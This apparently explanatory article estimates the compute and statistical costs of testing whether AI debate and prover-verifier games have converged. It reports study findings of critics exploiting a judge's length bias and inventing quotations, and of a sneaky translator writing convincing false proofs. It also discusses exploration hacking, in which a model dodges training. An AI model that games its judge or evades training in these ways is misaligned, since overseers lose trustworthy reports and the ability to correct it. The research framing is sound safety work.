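# The compute cost of convergence diagnostics when the players are large language models

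## What a convergence diagnostic measures in a game between language models

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. One family of proposals turns supervision into a game in which two AI players argue in front of a judge, and both train on the verdict as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the best-known version, debate, in *AI safety via debate*, conjecturing that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. A convergence diagnostic tests whether training has reached a point where neither player could raise its reward by playing differently.

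The simplest useful example has a proposer, which answers a question, and a critic, which attacks the answer. A judge with frozen weights reads both and decides whether the answer stands. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge votes eight times on each game. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from penalties for invalid formatting and overlong critiques, the two rewards add up to one, so the judged contest can be treated as zero-sum.

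### Why the theory needs players that have settled

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Most theoretical arguments for oversight games concern players at some kind of equilibrium, and are of little use for players whose strategies are still changing.

Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both sides would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Separately, they hoped that gradient descent could find such equilibria and stay near them. They noted that it might not stay near them if the players learned to be honest, forgot how to defend against dishonesty, and then lost to a stray dishonest move.

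Theorems for later protocols quantify how near to equilibrium the players must be. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. Its result concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other best-responds to it. If the prover can answer its own subclaims, and small errors in the subclaims do little damage to the conclusion, then the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$ in every approximate equilibrium where the players' rewards are less than $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ below the best they could achieve. Here $d$ is the depth of the debate and $\rho$ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to its subclaims.

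A majority vote with two-thirds of the evidence in favour has $\rho = 4$. At depth three, guaranteeing 95% correct answers then requires players within about 0.00004 of optimal, on payoffs that run from −1 to 1. Measuring a gain that small directly would take roughly hundreds of millions of games. Developers therefore cannot verify the premise of this theorem as it stands with any practical diagnostic, and those who invoke the theorem are extrapolating from much coarser evidence.

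Prover-verifier games, where a prover learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check, have the same dependence. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train a translator to rewrite a solver's solution in checkable form, alongside a "sneaky" translator that argues for wrong answers. They prove that the game is at equilibrium exactly when the rewriting keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every correct rewriting and rejects every argument for a wrong answer. They approximate this equilibrium by alternating rounds of training. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false proofs but still found them. The verifier had therefore improved, but it did not yet reject every argument for a wrong answer, as equilibrium requires.

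Some protocols place fewer demands on the training process. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side arguing for the correct answer has an efficient strategy that secures a good payoff whatever the opponent does. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, extend this kind of guarantee to the problems that prover-estimator debate handles. In their protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that it is best against every opponent. They add that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable in practice than training towards Stackelberg equilibria. This is plausible, since a player with a dominant strategy has no reason to adapt to its opponent, but the support they give for it is theoretical. Dominance also does not prevent the forgetting that Irving and colleagues worried about. Against a proposer that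 is always right, every critic in the protocol loses, good or bad, so nothing in the reward preserves the critic's ability to catch lies.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium in units of reward. Write $u(P, C)$ for the proposer's average reward when proposer $P$ meets critic $C$. The proposer could gain $\max_{P'} u(P', C) - u(P, C)$ by switching to its best response, and the critic could gain $u(P, C) - \min_{C'} u(P, C')$. Adding the two gives

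$$\text{exploitability}(P, C) = \max_{P'} u(P', C) - \min_{C'} u(P, C').$$

The sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls it NashConv and uses "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of players, so its exploitability figure for a two-player game is half the sum.

Suppose a proposer wins 60% of its games against the current critic. The best possible critic would reduce that to 45%, and the best possible proposer would win 70% against the current critic. The critic could therefore gain 0.15 and the proposer 0.10, so exploitability is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The players' current win rate against each other, which a training run logs by default, cancels out when the two gains are added.

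Two details of the definition matter more for language models than for poker. First, a strategy is a whole policy, covering every question the player might get. Second, equilibrium is defined by expected payoff. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that at equilibrium neither debater can improve its expected payoff with a different policy, so a critic losing a particular debate it could have won proves little about whether the debaters are at equilibrium.

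Exploitability also depends on the set of policies over which the maximum and minimum run. If policies can output any string, there is probably some critique that makes a given judge reject a perfect answer, so exploitability would be close to its ceiling for every pair of players. A useful diagnostic therefore measures how much an opponent of bounded ability could gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build such a bound into their theorem by limiting the estimator to a fixed amount of computation relative to the prover. An empirical diagnostic also has to bound its attackers, if only through the budget.

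### Rock-paper-scissors

A learner that trains at rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, switching at each update to whatever beats the copy, cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version draws with its own copy, so the self-play win rate, counting a draw as half a win, stays at 50% forever. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces the failure to an assumption built into self-play that a player that beats its predecessor also beats earlier versions.

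Exploitability measures how much the players could gain by changing strategy, which the win rate does not show. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so exploitability is 2, the largest possible value in this game. If both choose each move with equal probability, neither can gain by switching, so exploitability is 0.

| Pair of players | Average score | First player could gain | Second player could gain | Exploitability |
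|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock v. always rock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always rock v. even mixture | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even mixture v. even mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows that breaking even against a perfect player doesn't make a player hard to beat. Always-rock breaks even with the equilibrium strategy, yet it is as beatable as a player can be. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, found something similar when it matched ten language models against the exact equilibrium in 27 solved games. The frontier models broke even, but no model randomised the way the equilibrium does.

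*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that cycling occurs under a broad class of learning rules, including versions of gradient descent and multiplicative weights. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes over all the moves, almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The average of play over time does converge to equilibrium, but a developer who deploys the last checkpoint (a saved copy of a player at one point in training) is not deploying that average. The theorem assumes continuous time and a short list of moves, so it does not establish that a language model will cycle, though it does remove any presumption that one won't.

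A proposer and a critic have different roles, so symmetry does not fix their win rate at 50%, but their strategies can still cycle. Suppose a proposer cannot solve a problem and can hide the gap either in the algebra or in an unstated assumption. The critic, limited to 100 words, can examine only one of them. The proposer gradually shifts to whichever one the critic neglects, the critic follows, and the win rate averaged over a full cycle stays constant.

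### A flat curve, a still policy and an equilibrium

The reward curve can flatten while the players are still changing, and the players can stop changing without being at equilibrium.

The self-play win rate can hold steady while both players keep updating their strategies, and Kenton and colleagues note that this could happen in their own runs. They therefore played each checkpoint against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer improved against fixed critics until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic improved against fixed proposers until about 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. This is decent evidence that the players had stopped improving against opponents from nearby checkpoints.

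Players can also stop changing while they are still far from equilibrium. The learning rate may have decayed, or the reward may have stopped carrying information. Balduzzi and colleagues note that under the Elo model of playing strength, the gradient vanishes when one player far outclasses the other. A proposer that loses nearly every game gets nearly the same reward for everything it tries, so it has little to learn from even if a much better policy exists. The better policy may also never come up in sampling. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a local equilibrium, for which diminishing returns from training are some evidence, from an approximate global one. They think the most likely obstacle to reaching the global one is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

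Continued change in the players' strategies also doesn't show that they are out of equilibrium. A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, all with the same value, and the two players may move among them. For example, a proposer's prose style can keep changing without making the proposer exploitable.

### Two families of test, and why language models make them expensive

Cross-play pits players from different checkpoints or runs against each other. It can reveal a cycle, or a newer critic that an older proposer still beats, but only among players that already exist. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper looks simply better if the only players tested are rock and paper. The alternative is to freeze one player and train an attacker against it. As Timbers and colleagues explain, freezing one side turns the game into a single-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning can search for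 a best response. The attacker's gain is a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would get.

The two kinds of test can disagree badly. In Leduc poker, a toy version of the game, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement learning method and matched it against a near-equilibrium player. The agent lost an average of 0.72 per game, which makes it look fairly competent, but its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player choosing moves at random. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports a milder case with an agent for competitive Pokémon battles. After eight further rounds of training, the agent won 50.8% of 1,024 games against its earlier self, and the paper concludes that only an adapting opponent tests the equilibrium.

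Comparing two checkpoints over 1,024 games takes little compute when a program applies the rules and decides the winner. In the game that Kenton and colleagues trained, the same comparison would require 1,024 worked solutions with their hidden reasoning, 1,024 critiques and 8,192 judge verdicts. In the version without a critic, the judge's visible response ran to about 3,000 words early in training. At that length, the verdicts for one comparison would total nearly 25 million words.

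Attackers multiply the compute a diagnostic needs. In a small board game, an attacker is one more small network, and in the smallest games a computer can find the exact best response by searching the whole game tree. Exact calculation stops being practical at about the size of heads-up limit hold'em, which has roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. A 130-token critique drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can be any of $10^{650}$ strings, so the attacker has to be a language model with its own reinforcement learning run, and each of its training games needs new text and new verdicts.

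### Whether the settled point is honest

All of these tests use the judge's verdicts, so they can show at most that the judged game has converged, not that the players' answers are true. If a judge always sides with a long critique, whatever the proposer wrote, then a critic that writes long critiques wins every game, and neither player can do better by changing strategy. Exploitability is then zero whether or not the proposer's answers are true.

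Something close to this happened in early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, which put no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Word limits fixed this. The proposer's accuracy then peaked at about 75% and stayed there. Training without a critic peaked at 73% and then declined, while training on the true answers reached 77%. So this game seems to have settled at a reasonably good point, but confirming that requires the true answers.

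*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines honesty without considering training, by studying how much error remains when both debaters play optimally. Buhl and colleagues' safety argument likewise separates the claim that "training reached an approximate global equilibrium" from the claim that "the system is mostly correct in any such equilibrium", and each needs its own evidence. If the second claim is false, better convergence may do harm by bringing the players closer to whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

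A successful attack is ambiguous in the same way. When a newly trained critic lowers a frozen proposer's win rate, the drop counts as exploitability whether the critic found real mistakes or learned to mislead the judge. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained began inventing quotations from the proposer's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The win rate alone can't distinguish this from good criticism, so researchers also need questions with known answers or someone to read the transcripts.

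## What one game, one matrix and one trained attacker cost

The price of a convergence diagnostic is the number of games it plays times the price of a game, plus the price of any weight updates. With language models, calculating these prices means counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Companies that rent out models for training usually charge one rate for tokens read, a higher one for tokens written, and a separate one for tokens trained on.

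Write $I$ for the number of tokens the two players read over a whole game, $G$ for the number they write, and $V$ for the number of times the judge votes. With $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ as the prices per token read and written, playing one game costs

$$c_{\text{play}} = p_{\text{in}}\, I + p_{\text{out}}\, G + V c_{\text{judge}},$$

where $c_{\text{judge}}$ is the price of one verdict, which depends in the same way on what the judge reads and writes. A game used for training costs a further $p_{\text{train}}\, T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the transcripts that go into the weight update.

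### A debate between 30-billion-parameter players

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on competition mathematics using Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. This open-weight model takes little compute to run because it activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Wells and colleagues also kept the games short by capping the model's chain of thought at 768 tokens. Most debates that a developer would care about will take more compute than these.

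In a four-turn version of the game, the proposer reasons privately and writes a solution. The critic reasons privately and writes a critique, the proposer rebuts it, and the critic replies. These six pieces of text total about 4,600 tokens if each is 768 tokens long. Before writing each piece, a player reads its instructions and on average about two earlier pieces, so the players read roughly 10,000 tokens in total. The weight update processes each player's full transcript, about 3,500 tokens for the proposer and 4,200 for the critic.

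The prices below are those that Tinker, a service for training open-weight models, charged for this model before withdrawing it.

| Tokens in one debate | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by the players | 10,000 | $0.12 | $0.0012 |
| Written by the players | 4,600 | $0.30 | $0.0014 |
| Trained on | 7,700 | $0.36 | $0.0028 |
| Total | | | $0.0054 |

A training step of 512 debates (64 questions, each debated eight times) therefore costs a little over $2.50, and a run of 100 steps costs about $270. Playing a debate without updating any weights costs about a quarter of a cent.

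These figures leave out the cost of the judge. Suppose the judge is a model of about 8 billion parameters that reads some 3,500 tokens (the four visible turns and its instructions) and writes 300. One verdict then costs about $0.0009 at the November 2026 rates for Qwen3-8B in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the price list for Tinker. That adds a third to the cost of playing the game. Kenton and colleagues used eight votes per game, which would cost about $0.0031 even with a discount for re-reading the same transcript, more than the two players cost together.

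### The matrix and the attacker

A cross-play matrix has a row for each saved proposer and a column for each saved critic, and each cell holds the win rate for one pairing. With $m$ proposers, $n$ critics and $g$ games per cell, it costs

$$C_{\text{matrix}} = m \, n \, g \, c_{\text{play}}.$$

A trained attacker plays $B$ games in each of $S$ training steps. Its opponent is frozen, so the update covers only the attacker's own transcript, of length $T_a$:

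$$C_{\text{attacker}} = S \, B \, (c_{\text{play}} + p_{\text{train}}\, T_a).$$

A matrix with 20 checkpoints of each role and 400 games per cell estimates each win rate to within about five percentage points. It needs 160,000 debates and costs about $410, 1.5 times as much as the training run it is meant to check. Training a critic for 100 steps against a frozen proposer takes 51,200 debates and costs about $210. Measuring the finished critic takes another 400 debates and costs a dollar.

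The full cross-play matrix takes twice as much compute as the trained attacker, even though cross-play involves no training. A weight update adds about 60% to the compute for a game, but the matrix needs three times as many games. At 400 games a cell, the two take the same compute with about 14 checkpoints of each role. Judge votes widen the gap because both diagnostics use them in every game, and the matrix has more games.

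The comparison changes for exploitability, which adds up what both players could gain. Measuring it at one checkpoint requires training a critic and a proposer, which costs about $406, almost exactly the price of the matrix. Plotting it across all 20 checkpoints requires 40 attackers and costs about $8,100. The usual assumption is therefore right for a curve of exploitability over training, but not for a test of the final checkpoint alone.

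The two diagnostics also differ in how long they take, because all the games in a matrix can run at once with enough hardware, but an attacker must finish each training step before starting the next. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured about 17 minutes per debate over logic puzzles with Gemini models and 25 with Claude models, excluding the time to write the proposer's first answer. At that pace, 100 training steps would take 28 to 41 hours, however many machines the developer rented.

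### What moves these figures

**Game length.** Players usually re-read all earlier turns before each new one. In a game with $k$ turns of $\ell$ tokens each, they then write $k\ell$ tokens but read about $\ell k(k-1)/2$. Going from six turns to twelve doubles the tokens written and more than quadruples the tokens read.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) shows the effect in a different kind of debate, in which small models read each other's answers over several rounds. Across 23 models, the debating models generated about as much text as a control method with a matched budget but read roughly ten times as much. Total token use was 2.3 to 4.1 times the control's, depending on the task. Caching makes the extra reading cheaper, since most models on the Tinker list cost a fifth as much per token when the input repeats text the service has already processed.

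**Hidden reasoning.** The 30-billion-parameter debate is cheap partly because each player's reasoning is capped at 768 tokens. If each player reasoned for 10,000 tokens before its first turn, a debate would cost about $0.008, three times as much. The matrix would cost $1,300 and the trained critic about $660. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues imposed the cap to weaken the players artificially, because the model nearly saturated the dataset without it. Kenton and colleagues let their own players reason long enough to work at full strength on harder problems. Developers can't save money by shortening a production model's reasoning when they test whether it has converged, because that effectively makes it a different player.

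**Model size.** The price per token varies far more than the number of tokens. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, a stronger model wrote and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Costs per debate ranged from $0.003 to $1.55, although the longest debates used only three times as many tokens as the shortest. The last column shows their price for a full debate multiplied by the 160,000 games of a 20 × 20 matrix.

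| Debaters / judge | Task | One verdict alone | Critic's opening and verdict | Full debate | 20 × 20 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | $0.001 | $0.002 | $0.003 | $480 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | $0.009 | $0.012 | $0.033 | $5,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.059 | $9,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.49 | $78,000 |
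| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic puzzles | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.55 | $248,000 |

These costs assume that the proposer's solution already exists, so they understate the cost of a game played from scratch. The gpt-oss figures also omit any reasoning that the provider did not return. In the short format, with one critique and no rebuttals, a single verdict makes up roughly half to three quarters of the cost. Casting eight votes would make the judge by far the largest item.

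Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy, and the short format uses between a quarter and two thirds as much compute. This is a good reason to train on a shorter game, but a weaker reason to shorten the game only for the diagnostic, because players trained with rebuttals may be at equilibrium in the long game and exploitable in the short one. Elasky and colleagues did not study the value of rebuttals during training.

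The same debate can be repriced using the models Tinker offered in November 2026. Thinking Machines had retired Qwen3-30B-A3B in June, and the closest successor by size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, costs nearly four times as much to train. This estimate keeps the token counts fixed and excludes the judge.

| Player model | One debate, no update | 100-step run | 20 × 20 matrix | 100-step critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
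| Qwen3-30B-A3B (retired) | $0.0026 | $274 | $413 | $210 |
| gpt-oss-20B | $0.0039 | $354 | $619 | $283 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $0.011 | $1,010 | $1,700 | $800 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.175 | $21,600 | $28,000 | $15,800 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes about 80 times as much compute to train as the retired Qwen model. A bigger model increases the compute for training and diagnostics alike, so the diagnostics barely change as a share of the run. The matrix takes 1.3 times as much compute as the run for Kimi and 1.5 times for Qwen, and the trained critic takes about three quarters as much for both. A developer with enough compute to train the bigger model can therefore probably run the same diagnostics.

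Tinker trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Kenton and colleagues updated every parameter, which takes more memory. It would probably also make the weight update a larger share of the cost, and so make the matrix cheaper relative to the trained attacker.

When the critic speaks only after the proposer has finished, the solution doesn't depend on which critic will read it. Each of the 20 proposers can write 400 solutions once and show them to all 20 critics, so the matrix needs 8,000 solutions instead of 160,000. In the 30-billion-parameter debate, this saves only about a fifth of the players' compute, because most of the tokens come after the solution. It could save most of the compute if the proposer reasons at length and the critic is limited to 100 words.

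Kenton and colleagues already do something similar in training. They generate the early turns of a game once, pick a turn at random, and sample several alternative versions of that turn from the same starting point. Similarly, a critic could train against a frozen proposer using saved solutions. But when solutions are reused, one unlucky batch affects a whole row of the matrix.

**Repeated seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end up far apart. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained five copies of one configuration on a strategy game for 24 hours each. They rated the copies on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten games for every one lost. After about 4,600 training iterations, three copies had ratings above 1,900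 and the other two had plateaued below 1,000. Those two started improving again only after about 16 and 20 hours, and one of them still finished more than 400 points behind the best.

Those were self-play runs, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning could get stuck in the same way. A developer who trained one attacker and stopped early might conclude that the frozen player was hard to beat when the attacker had not yet started learning. Using five seeds in each role raises the cost of measuring exploitability at one checkpoint from $406 to about $2,000.

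Running the original training with three seeds and playing all the resulting checkpoints against each other gives a 60 × 60 matrix, which costs nine times as much as a 20 × 20 one, or about $3,700.

### Long agentic games

A competition mathematics problem is short compared with the work that developers most want to oversee, such as writing software or doing research. Agent benchmarks give a rough price for games that long. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents through nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, an average of $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar total, about $46,000, for a later version of the leaderboard with more runs.

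At $1.84 a game, a 20 × 20 matrix with 400 games per cell costs about $294,000, and an attacker that plays 51,200 games costs about $94,000 before any weight updates. An oversight game would probably cost more at the same prices, because each attempt on the leaderboard involved only one agent. A critic would also have to read a long record of the agent's actions, and a judge would have to read both the record and the critique.

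Grading an attempt at a task can cost more than the attempt itself. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of about $400 for one attempt at a paper in PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine learning papers. Grading the attempt cost $66 with the small model o3-mini as judge, and would have cost about $830 with the stronger o1. A developer who worries that a weak judge is easy to fool pays for a stronger one in every matrix cell and training step.

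Individual costs also vary widely around the $1.84 average. On a benchmark of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 for one combination of model and software and $1,577 for another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Because dollar figures date quickly, anyone planning a diagnostic is better off recording tokens and multiplying by current prices.

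### The same tournament in a game with cheap moves

Straka and colleagues ran cross-play on Generals.io, a two-player strategy game in which each side commands armies on a partly hidden map. Each game takes very little compute. To compare two reward schemes, they took 104 checkpoints from eight training runs and had every pair play 256 games, for a total of 5,356 pairs and about 1.37 million games.

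A simulator running on a graphics processor (GPU) handles over 40 million turns per second. The tournament capped each game at 1,024 turns, so simulating all the games takes at most about half a minute. Running the players takes longer. In a related experiment, one GPU took about nine seconds to play 262,144 turns and update the network. At that rate, the whole tournament would take roughly half a day on one GPU, or about $35 at $2.50 an hour. Training the eight runs took 382 GPU-hours, so the tournament added roughly 3% to the bill.

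| Type of game | Price per game | 1.37 million games |
|---|---|---|
| Generals.io | under $0.0001 | about $35 |
| 30-billion-parameter debate, players only | $0.0026 | $3,500 |
| Long agentic task | $1.84 | $2.5 million |

Because Generals.io gives both players the same role, each pair of checkpoints needs only one cell. A debate between 104 proposers and 104 critics would need about twice as many cells, which would double the prices in the lower two rows. These diagnostics come from research on board games and video games, where matrices this large are a sensible default, but almost no one can afford them for language models playing long games.

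### Diagnostics as a share of the training run

Language models rarely take more compute to evaluate than to train, but there are precedents elsewhere. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes The Well, a benchmark for scientific simulation in which testing one new model design requires training it 80 times. Trained attackers are similar, since each measurement is a training run.

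The share also depends on how long the original run was. A matrix takes the same compute whether the checkpoints come from 100 steps or 1,000, so the 20 × 20 matrix is 151% of the training compute for the shorter run and 15% for the longer one. An attacker's share falls only if 100 steps of attacker training are still enough to beat a player that trained for 1,000, which is doubtful.

Large developers may also mind a high percentage less than academic groups do. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, and 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's over slightly later periods. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If debate is only one stage of a final run,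 a diagnostic that uses as much compute as that stage adds little to the developer's total R&D compute.

The table's figures are for the debate between 30-billion-parameter models, with 400 games per matrix cell and attackers trained for 100 steps. The "with judge" columns include the compute for eight votes per game from the 8-billion-parameter judge, in both the training run and the diagnostics.

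| Diagnostic | Games | Players only | Share of run | With judge | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The 100-step training run itself* | 51,200 | $274 | 100% | $432 | 100% |
| One pair of checkpoints | 400 | $1 | 0.4% | $2 | 0.5% |
| Final proposer against 20 saved critics | 8,000 | $21 | 8% | $45 | 10% |
| Full 20 × 20 matrix | 160,000 | $413 | 151% | $905 | 210% |
| One trained critic | 51,200 | $210 | 76% | $367 | 85% |
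| One trained attacker in each role | 102,400 | $406 | 148% | $721 | 167% |
| Five seeds in each role | 512,000 | $2,030 | 740% | $3,610 | 840% |
| One attacker in each role at 20 checkpoints | 2,048,000 | $8,120 | 2,960% | $14,430 | 3,340% |

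## Noise and bias in judged outcomes

The number of games a diagnostic needs depends on how noisy the win rate is. The 400 games per cell in the cost estimates give a margin of error of five points only if the games are independent, and games between language models often aren't. The judge adds more noise, as well as systematic errors that more games don't remove.

### Three sources of variance

A measured win rate varies for three reasons. Some questions are harder for the proposer than others, so a different set of questions would give a different result. The players sample their text, so a second game on the same question goes differently. The judge can also return different verdicts on the same transcript.

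Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, split the variance of benchmark scores in this way. For a game with $Q$ questions, $G$ games per question and $K$ votes per game, their formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{QG} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{QGK}.$$

Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance between questions, $\sigma_g^2$ the variance between games on the same question, and $\sigma_v^2$ the variance between votes on the same transcript. The square root of the total is the standard error, and about 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true win rate.

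If each vote is a yes or a no, the three variances add up to $w(1-w)$, which is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%. The table below assumes that each is a third of this, or 1/12. The question variance is 1/12 when win rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Design | Games | Votes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, one game each, one vote | 400 | 400 | 2.50 |
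| The same, with eight votes per game | 400 | 3,200 | 2.10 |
| The same, with two games per question | 800 | 800 | 2.04 |
| 800 questions, one game each, one vote | 800 | 800 | 1.77 |

Adding a question reduces all three terms. If new questions take no resources to obtain, it is never worth playing the same question twice to measure a single win rate.

**Another vote** reduces only the last term, so it has to be cheap. With one game per question, the best number of votes is

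$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_g^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{game}}}{c_{\text{vote}}}},$$

where $c_{\text{vote}}$ is the price of one more vote and $c_{\text{game}}$ the price of everything else. In the debate between 30-billion-parameter models, the first verdict costs about $0.0009 and each later one, at the discount for re-reading, about $0.0003. The formula then gives two votes. Using eight would cost about 27% more for the same precision. In the short format that Elasky and colleagues tested, a verdict costs at least as much as the critique, so one vote is enough.

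Kenton and colleagues reward players with the average vote, whose expected value is the same for any number of votes, so a diagnostic can use two votes and still measure the same game. If the majority decided the winner, changing the number of votes would change the payoffs. For example, a transcript with a 60% chance of winning each vote has a 71% chance of winning a majority of seven.

When each new question takes a lot of compute, the best use of additional compute is another game on the same question. The compute for a question includes anything its games share, such as a reference answer or a saved solution. If several critics review the same saved solution, and producing it takes eight times as much compute as one critique and its verdict, the best design has about four critiques per solution, again assuming equal variances.

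More games also help when a developer runs out of questions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a benchmark with a fixed number of items, $N_0$, where the only goal is to estimate the average over those items. The variance from choosing questions is then multiplied by $1 - Q/N_0$, which reaches zero when every item is in use. This reduction applies when a developer asks only whether the players have converged on their training questions. If the developer asks about questions the players will meet in deployment, that variance still counts in full.

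Variance is rarely split equally among its sources. Zhu and colleagues estimated it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions scored from 1 to 10. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, the question variance was 1.53 and the text-sampling variance was 0.27. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.39 and zero. The remaining variance, which includes judge noise, was 1.49 for Qwen and 0.83 for Claude. Text sampling might therefore matter little for strong players, although a debate has more points at which sampled texts can diverge than a chat reply does.

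A pilot can settle this for a particular game. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small one that varies each factor, followed by a calculation of which extra spending would reduce the error most. For a debate, 50 questions with four games each and four votes per game would be reasonable, and would cost about a dollar with the 30-billion-parameter players. The variance among votes on one transcript estimates $\sigma_v^2$. The variance among games on one question, minus the part due to votes, estimates $\sigma_g^2$. The variance among questions, minus the part due to games and votes, estimates $\sigma_q^2$.

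Judge noise also differs between transcripts. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of judge calls when some items are noisier than others. Adding votes only where the first two disagree biases the average of all the votes. If the judge accepts a transcript 90% of the time, and each disagreement triggers two more votes, the expected average is 93.6%. One fix is to use the first two votes only to decide where more are needed, and leave them out of the average.

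### How many games a given gap needs

A test at 5% significance raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. Its power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the sample size for any combination of the two. At 5% significance and 80% power, telling a win rate from 50% when the true gap is $\delta$ takes

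$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

independent games. Comparing two measured win rates takes twice as many on each side, because both are noisy. Exploitability is a difference between two measured win rates, so it needs the larger number.

| True gap | Games to tell a win rate from 50% | Games on each side to compare two win rates | Cost of the first column, 30-billion-parameter debate, one vote | Cost of the first column, long agentic task |
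|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 392 | $0.70 | $360 |
| 5 points | 784 | 1,568 | $2.70 | $1,440 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 | $17 | $9,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many games. With 400 games per cross-play cell, it is possible to reliably detect a seven-point departure from 50%, or a ten-point difference between two cells. Cycles with smaller margins could easily go unnoticed.

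Testing many cells of a matrix also produces false positives. At 5% significance, about 20 of 400 cells will look significant even if none has a real effect. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which nearly triples the games needed in each cell. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, applies less conservative corrections across every pair of models it compares.

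These sample sizes are for detecting a difference, but convergence means that any difference is small. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show this, since a test with 20 games would rarely find one. A better method is an equivalence test, in which the developer chooses in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then tests whether the data rule out a larger one. For a player whose true win rate is 50%, showing that it is within five points of 50% takes about 860 games at 80% power.

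### Games on the same question are not independent

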